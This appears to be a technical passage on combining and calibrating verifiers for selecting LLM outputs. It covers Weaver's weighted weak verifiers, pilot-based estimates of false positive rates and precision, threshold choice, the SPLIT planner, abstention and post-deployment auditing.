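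When a candidate must pass two verifiers, the faster one should usually run first. Suppose a full test suite takes 60 seconds per program and a quick test takes one second. If the quick test removes 90% of programs, the average time per program falls from 60 seconds to 7. If it removes only 1%, the average rises to 60.4 seconds.

A filter improves accuracy only if it removes wrong candidates that the next verifier would have chosen. Orlanski and colleagues tested this by checking where their small ranking model had placed the programs each filter removed. Programs with syntax errors had an average rank of 97 out of 128, so the ranker was already unlikely to choose them. Programs that failed a test had an average rank of 65, and some were near the top. Across their experiments, filtering with tests before ranking was 11.64 times faster than running the full test suite and lost about 8% of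 its accuracy.

The filter can also handle checks that the second verifier does badly. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) found that a one-billion-parameter language model became much worse at checking arithmetic as the number of sums grew, but did far better when it wrote code to do them. In their method, the model first uses code to discard solutions with calculation errors, then scores the rest. With this verifier, Llama-3.2 1B outperformed Llama-3.1 8B on MATH.

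The "either may accept" arrangement suits a first verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers but rejects many correct ones. Huang and colleagues used it in training, with a language model checking only the answers that a rule rejected. On a fixed set of answers, this combination raised recall by about 3 percentage points while keeping precision above 98%. The model alone sometimes had lower recall than the combination, because small models can reason too long about easy comparisons and reject correct answers that a rule accepts.

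When a model rechecks the answers that a rule rejects, the precision of the combination depends on what share of all the answers are correct. Suppose the rule accepts 93% of correct answers and 0.5% of wrong ones, and the model then accepts half of the correct answers the rule rejected and 3% of the wrong ones. When 80% of answers are correct, the combined precision is 99%. When only 1% are correct, adding the model lowers precision from 65% to 22%. A developer should therefore test the combination on problems as hard as those it will be used on.

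### Weaver and weighted verdicts

A group of weak verifiers can perform better if the more accurate ones get more weight. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) built Weaver from 33 reward models and LLM judges. Weaver converts every score into an accept or reject verdict, using thresholds based on a small labelled sample, and drops verifiers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. It then uses how often the remaining verifiers agree to estimate each one's accuracy without further labels.

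This works because accurate verifiers agree more often than chance predicts. Let C₁₂ be the probability that verifiers 1 and 2 both accept a candidate, minus the product of their separate acceptance rates. If their errors are independent,

C₁₂ = p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂,

where p is the share of correct candidates and J is a verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. With three verifiers, the unknowns can be separated:

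J₁² = C₁₂ × C₁₃ / (p(1 − p) × C₂₃).

For example, if p = 0.5, C₁₂ = 0.09, and C₁₃ and C₂₃ are both 0.06, then J₁² is 0.36, so J₁ is either 0.6 or −0.6. Choosing 0.6 requires assuming that most verifiers do better than chance. Weaver applies the same idea to all pairs at once and finds the best fit numerically.

It then converts each verdict into a change in the odds that a candidate is correct. If a verifier accepts 80% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds by 4. If a weaker verifier accepts 60% of correct candidates and 50% of wrong ones, its rejection multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. When the first accepts and the second rejects, the odds rise by a factor of 3.2, whereas an unweighted vote would be tied.

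Saad-Falcon and colleagues' main test drew 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B. GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA.

| Selection method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 78.0% | 42.9% |
| Majority voting | 83.0% | 47.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% |
| Best possible selection | 98.6% | 81.0% |

Iyengar analysed the scores released with Weaver and found that they also selected well on MATH-500. On GPQA, they reached only about 43%, less than a single judge call did. The two studies used different sets of GPQA questions, and neither explains the gap.

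Weaver's settings could be part of the reason. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests, accuracy on GPQA Diamond was only 52.0% when every verifier used a threshold of 0.5, and it was the same when they kept all the verifiers. Shared errors are another possible cause, since Weaver can rate verifiers as accurate when they agree on the same wrong answers. Either way, a method that does well on one benchmark still needs a pilot on the actual task.

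Running all 33 verifiers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the verifiers' combined score. It kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy on GPQA Diamond and cut the computation for verification by 99.97%. In *Beyond Strict Verification*, Saad-Falcon and Juravsky used this small model to choose better and worse answers as training examples for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, but the training runs were unsuccessful.

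### A worked pilot

Suppose a developer labels 200 candidates and finds that 60 are correct and 140 are wrong. The verifier accepts 54 of the correct ones and 7 of the wrong ones, so its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%. Its precision on this sample is 54/61, or 89%.

That precision applies only where 30% of candidates are correct. On a task that the generator solves 5% of the time, the precision ceiling is

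(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 49%.

Seven false acceptances are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from 2.4% to 10%.

| False positive rate | Precision ceiling on the 5% task |
|---|---|
| 2.4% (lower end) | 66% |
| 5% (pilot estimate) | 49% |
| 10% (upper end) | 32% |

The true positive rate is also uncertain, with an interval from 80% to 95%, but the ceiling only varies from 46% to 50% across that range. Labelling more wrong candidates is therefore more useful than labelling more correct ones. If the developer labelled 560 wrong candidates and the verifier accepted 28, the interval for the false positive rate would shrink to between 3.5% and 7.1%, and the ceiling would lie between 40% and 58%. Even if the verifier had accepted none of the original 140, the false positive rate could plausibly be 2.1%, and the ceiling could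 be as low as 69%.

These intervals assume that the candidates are independent, but candidates for the same problem often share a mistake, and a weak test suite may accept every candidate that makes it. If the pilot has ten wrong candidates from each of 14 problems, and the correlation between verdicts within a problem is 0.3, the 140 candidates carry about as much information as 38 independent ones. One candidate from each of many problems gives a better estimate of the average error rate. Sampling several candidates per problem still helps show whether errors are concentrated in a few problems.

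The developer also needs to know how often the generator solves new tasks, which may differ from the pilot. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from medical testing that estimates this from the verifier's acceptance rate:

solve rate = (acceptance rate − f) / (t − f),

where t and f are the true and false positive rates. If the verifier accepts 9.25% of new candidates, the estimate is (0.0925 − 0.05)/0.85, or 5%. But with f anywhere between 2.4% and 10%, the same acceptance rate fits any solve rate from zero to about 8%. On hard tasks, most acceptances may be errors, so a small mistake in f matters a great deal.

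Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten correct and ten wrong candidates first, then using the results to decide whether to label more correct or more wrong ones. In this example, their variance formula implies labelling about 14 wrong candidates for every correct one.

### Why a new generator needs a new pilot

A new generator changes both the share of correct candidates and the kinds of mistakes in the wrong ones. Suppose an upgrade doubles the solve rate from 5% to 10%, but its subtler mistakes raise the verifier's false positive rate from 5% to 15%. If the true positive rate stays at 90%, the precision ceiling falls from 49% to 40%. A large search would then do worse with the upgraded generator, and a pilot run on the old generator would not reveal this.

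In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how much a judge's accuracy can change between generators. Two judges assessed two models' answers in two subjects of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The table gives t − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

| Subject and judge | Answers from Gemma 3 12B | Answers from Qwen 2.5 7B |
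|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The differences in mathematics could be due to chance, but those in biology are too large. Mistral Large may have been no better than guessing on Gemma 3's biology answers. A shared model family doesn't explain the pattern, since both judges did worse on the Gemma answers.

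Correcting one generator's scores with error rates measured on another can therefore give misleading results. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, this correction made the more accurate model look worse, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. A change of subject, prompt or judge is also a reason to repeat the pilot.

### Choosing the number of candidates and the threshold

The best threshold depends on how many attempts the search can make. Suppose the pilot verifier returns scores, and a stricter threshold would accept 50% of correct candidates and 0.5% of wrong ones. On the task with a 5% solve rate, the success formula gives these results:

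| Threshold | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, submit at random | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Lenient (accepts 90% and 5%) | 4.5% | 30% | 49% |
| Strict (accepts 50% and 0.5%) | 2.5% | 22% | 80% |

With one attempt, a filter can only lose correct answers. The lenient threshold is better with a few candidates, and the strict one is better with about 25 or more.

The pilot of 200 is too small to establish a false positive rate as low as 0.5%, because at that rate it would be expected to produce fewer than one false acceptance. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.5%, the verifier would have to reject all of 598 wrong candidates. The developer should also choose the threshold on one part of the pilot and measure its performance on another, because the threshold that looks best may fit the first part only by chance.

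The bug-fixing agent that Iyengar studied shows the same pattern. Filtering a single attempt lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best filtering plan used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. Submitting the top-scoring attempt did as well as using no verifier when there was one attempt, and beat every threshold when there were two or more.

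### Planning from a pilot

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT (October 2026), automates these choices. It uses a pilot to estimate how difficulty varies between problems, how often the verifier errs, and how often different generators fail on the same problems. It then predicts the success rate of every allowed combination of generators, sample counts, judge calls and thresholds within a budget, and chooses the best.

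Iyengar calibrated it on half of each benchmark's tasks and tested its choices on the other half. The table shows how far several fixed rules fell below the best choice in hindsight, averaged over budgets or numbers of attempts.

| Fixed rule | Benchmark | Loss with the rule | Loss with SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the strongest generator | MATH, simulated verifier | 12.4 points | 0.5 points |
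| Always make one judge call | GPQA | 2.6 points | 0.02 points |
| Always make nine judge calls | GPQA | 3.8 points | 0.02 points |
| Always use a threshold of 0.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 2.6 points | 0.3 points |
| Never use a verifier | SWE-bench Verified | 3.6 points | 0.3 points |

The strongest generator did badly on MATH because small budgets were too small for even one sample from it. With a budget of four samples from the 8-billion-parameter model, SPLIT drew three and solved 36% of problems.

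Some fixed rules performed almost as well as SPLIT in some settings. For example, on CodeContests with real tests, SPLIT's advantage over always using the strongest generator was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

The comparison also somewhat favours SPLIT, because the table uses different versions of it for different benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that assumed the same verifier error rates for every bug lost 2.4 points, almost as much as the fixed threshold. A version that chose between the two error models automatically lost 0.6.

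The pilots were also larger than the worked example above. With 32 candidates for each of 64 calibration problems, the MATH pilot needed 2,048 labels per generator. These labels take little effort to produce if reference answers are available, but not if experts have to read every candidate.

SPLIT is more reliable for choosing a plan than for predicting its success rate, because an error that affects every option equally doesn't change which one is best. When the search submitted the top-scoring bug fix, SPLIT's forecasts were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 for a simple curve fitted to the pilot. All the forecasting methods did badly when a small pilot contained only old AI systems and the test included newer ones.

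The pilot can also show whether a second generator is worth adding. On MATH, adding Gemma-7B to Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 1.6 points, because the two models mostly failed on the same problems. If they had failed independently, the gain would have been about 5 points.

If the search picks at random among accepted candidates, it can save computation by stopping at the first acceptance. In simulations on CodeContests, stopping early used 5% to 25% less of the budget with about the same success rate. A planner that used the saved computation on unsolved problems and updated its choice of generator as it went raised the success rate by 0.56 points on average.

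### When to abstain or ask a person

A search should abstain when an answer is too likely to be wrong to be worth submitting. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and no answer is worth 0. If q is the probability that the answer is correct, submitting it is worthwhile when q − c(1 − q) is above zero, which means

q > c/(1 + c).

With c = 1, the answer must be more than 50% likely to be correct, and with c = 4, more than 80%. The pilot verifier reaches at most 49% on the hard task, which is below both thresholds.

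Asking a person may be better than abstaining. If a person always finds the right answer at a cost of h points, asking is worth 1 − h. This beats abstaining whenever h is below 1, and it beats submitting the search's answer when

(1 + c)(1 − q) > h.

With c = 4 and q = 90%, asking a person is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is below 0.5 points. Real reviewers also make mistakes, which makes asking them less valuable.

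It is hard to know q for a particular answer. A judge's stated confidence isn't enough, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) warns that an arbitrary confidence threshold doesn't guarantee any particular error rate among the verdicts that pass it. Its system, designed for factual questions, sets the threshold to control that error rate. When the judge is unsure, the system searches the web for evidence and tries again. If it is still unsure, it abstains and flags the case for a person.

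*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends this to a choice among several candidates. The method first makes a shortlist that has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the answer people would prefer, then picks one answer from it or abstains. The guarantee concerns agreement with people's preferences, so it is only as good as those preferences. It also requires calibration examples that resemble the new cases.

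Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge can save money, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the first judge makes confidently. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three low-priced LLM judges repeated nearly all of the errors that a judge called JEV made most confidently. Using JEV first and the others as backup cost less than using the best single judge, but was barely more accurate. Auditors should therefore check some confident verdicts as well as uncertain ones.

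A person can sometimes check single claims instead of whole candidates. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) splits answers to questions about medical images into separate claims and checks those most likely to change which answer is chosen. If the two leading answers differ only on whether a scan shows a fracture, a reviewer can check just that. In an idealised case where 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, checking each claim once identifies the right candidate. Checking whole candidates would take 60 checks to exceed a 95% chance of success. Real candidates rarely divide so neatly into claims, and the method improved selection only when the checks were reliable and addressed a real disagreement between candidates.

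### Auditing after deployment

An audit applies the trusted check to a random sample of the search's results. Most of the sample should be submitted answers, because the error rate among these top-scoring candidates can differ from the rate among all accepted ones. The auditor should also check some rejected candidates, especially on tasks where the verifier accepted nothing, to find correct answers that the verifier missed.

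Suppose the pilot suggests that 10% of submitted answers are wrong, and an auditor checks 50 each week. If the error rate is still 10%, the auditor will find ten or more wrong answers in only about 2% of weeks, so finding that many is a good reason to investigate. If the rate has doubled to 20%, the auditor has only a 56% chance of finding ten or more in a given week, but a 91% chance of doing so at least once in three weeks.

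The verifier's acceptance rate is easier to monitor because it needs no labels. A sudden rise may mean that the tasks have become easier, the generator has improved, or the verifier is accepting more wrong answers. Labelling a few dozen of the newly accepted candidates will usually show whether the extra acceptances are mostly errors. If they are, the developer should stop relying on the old threshold and repeat the pilot.
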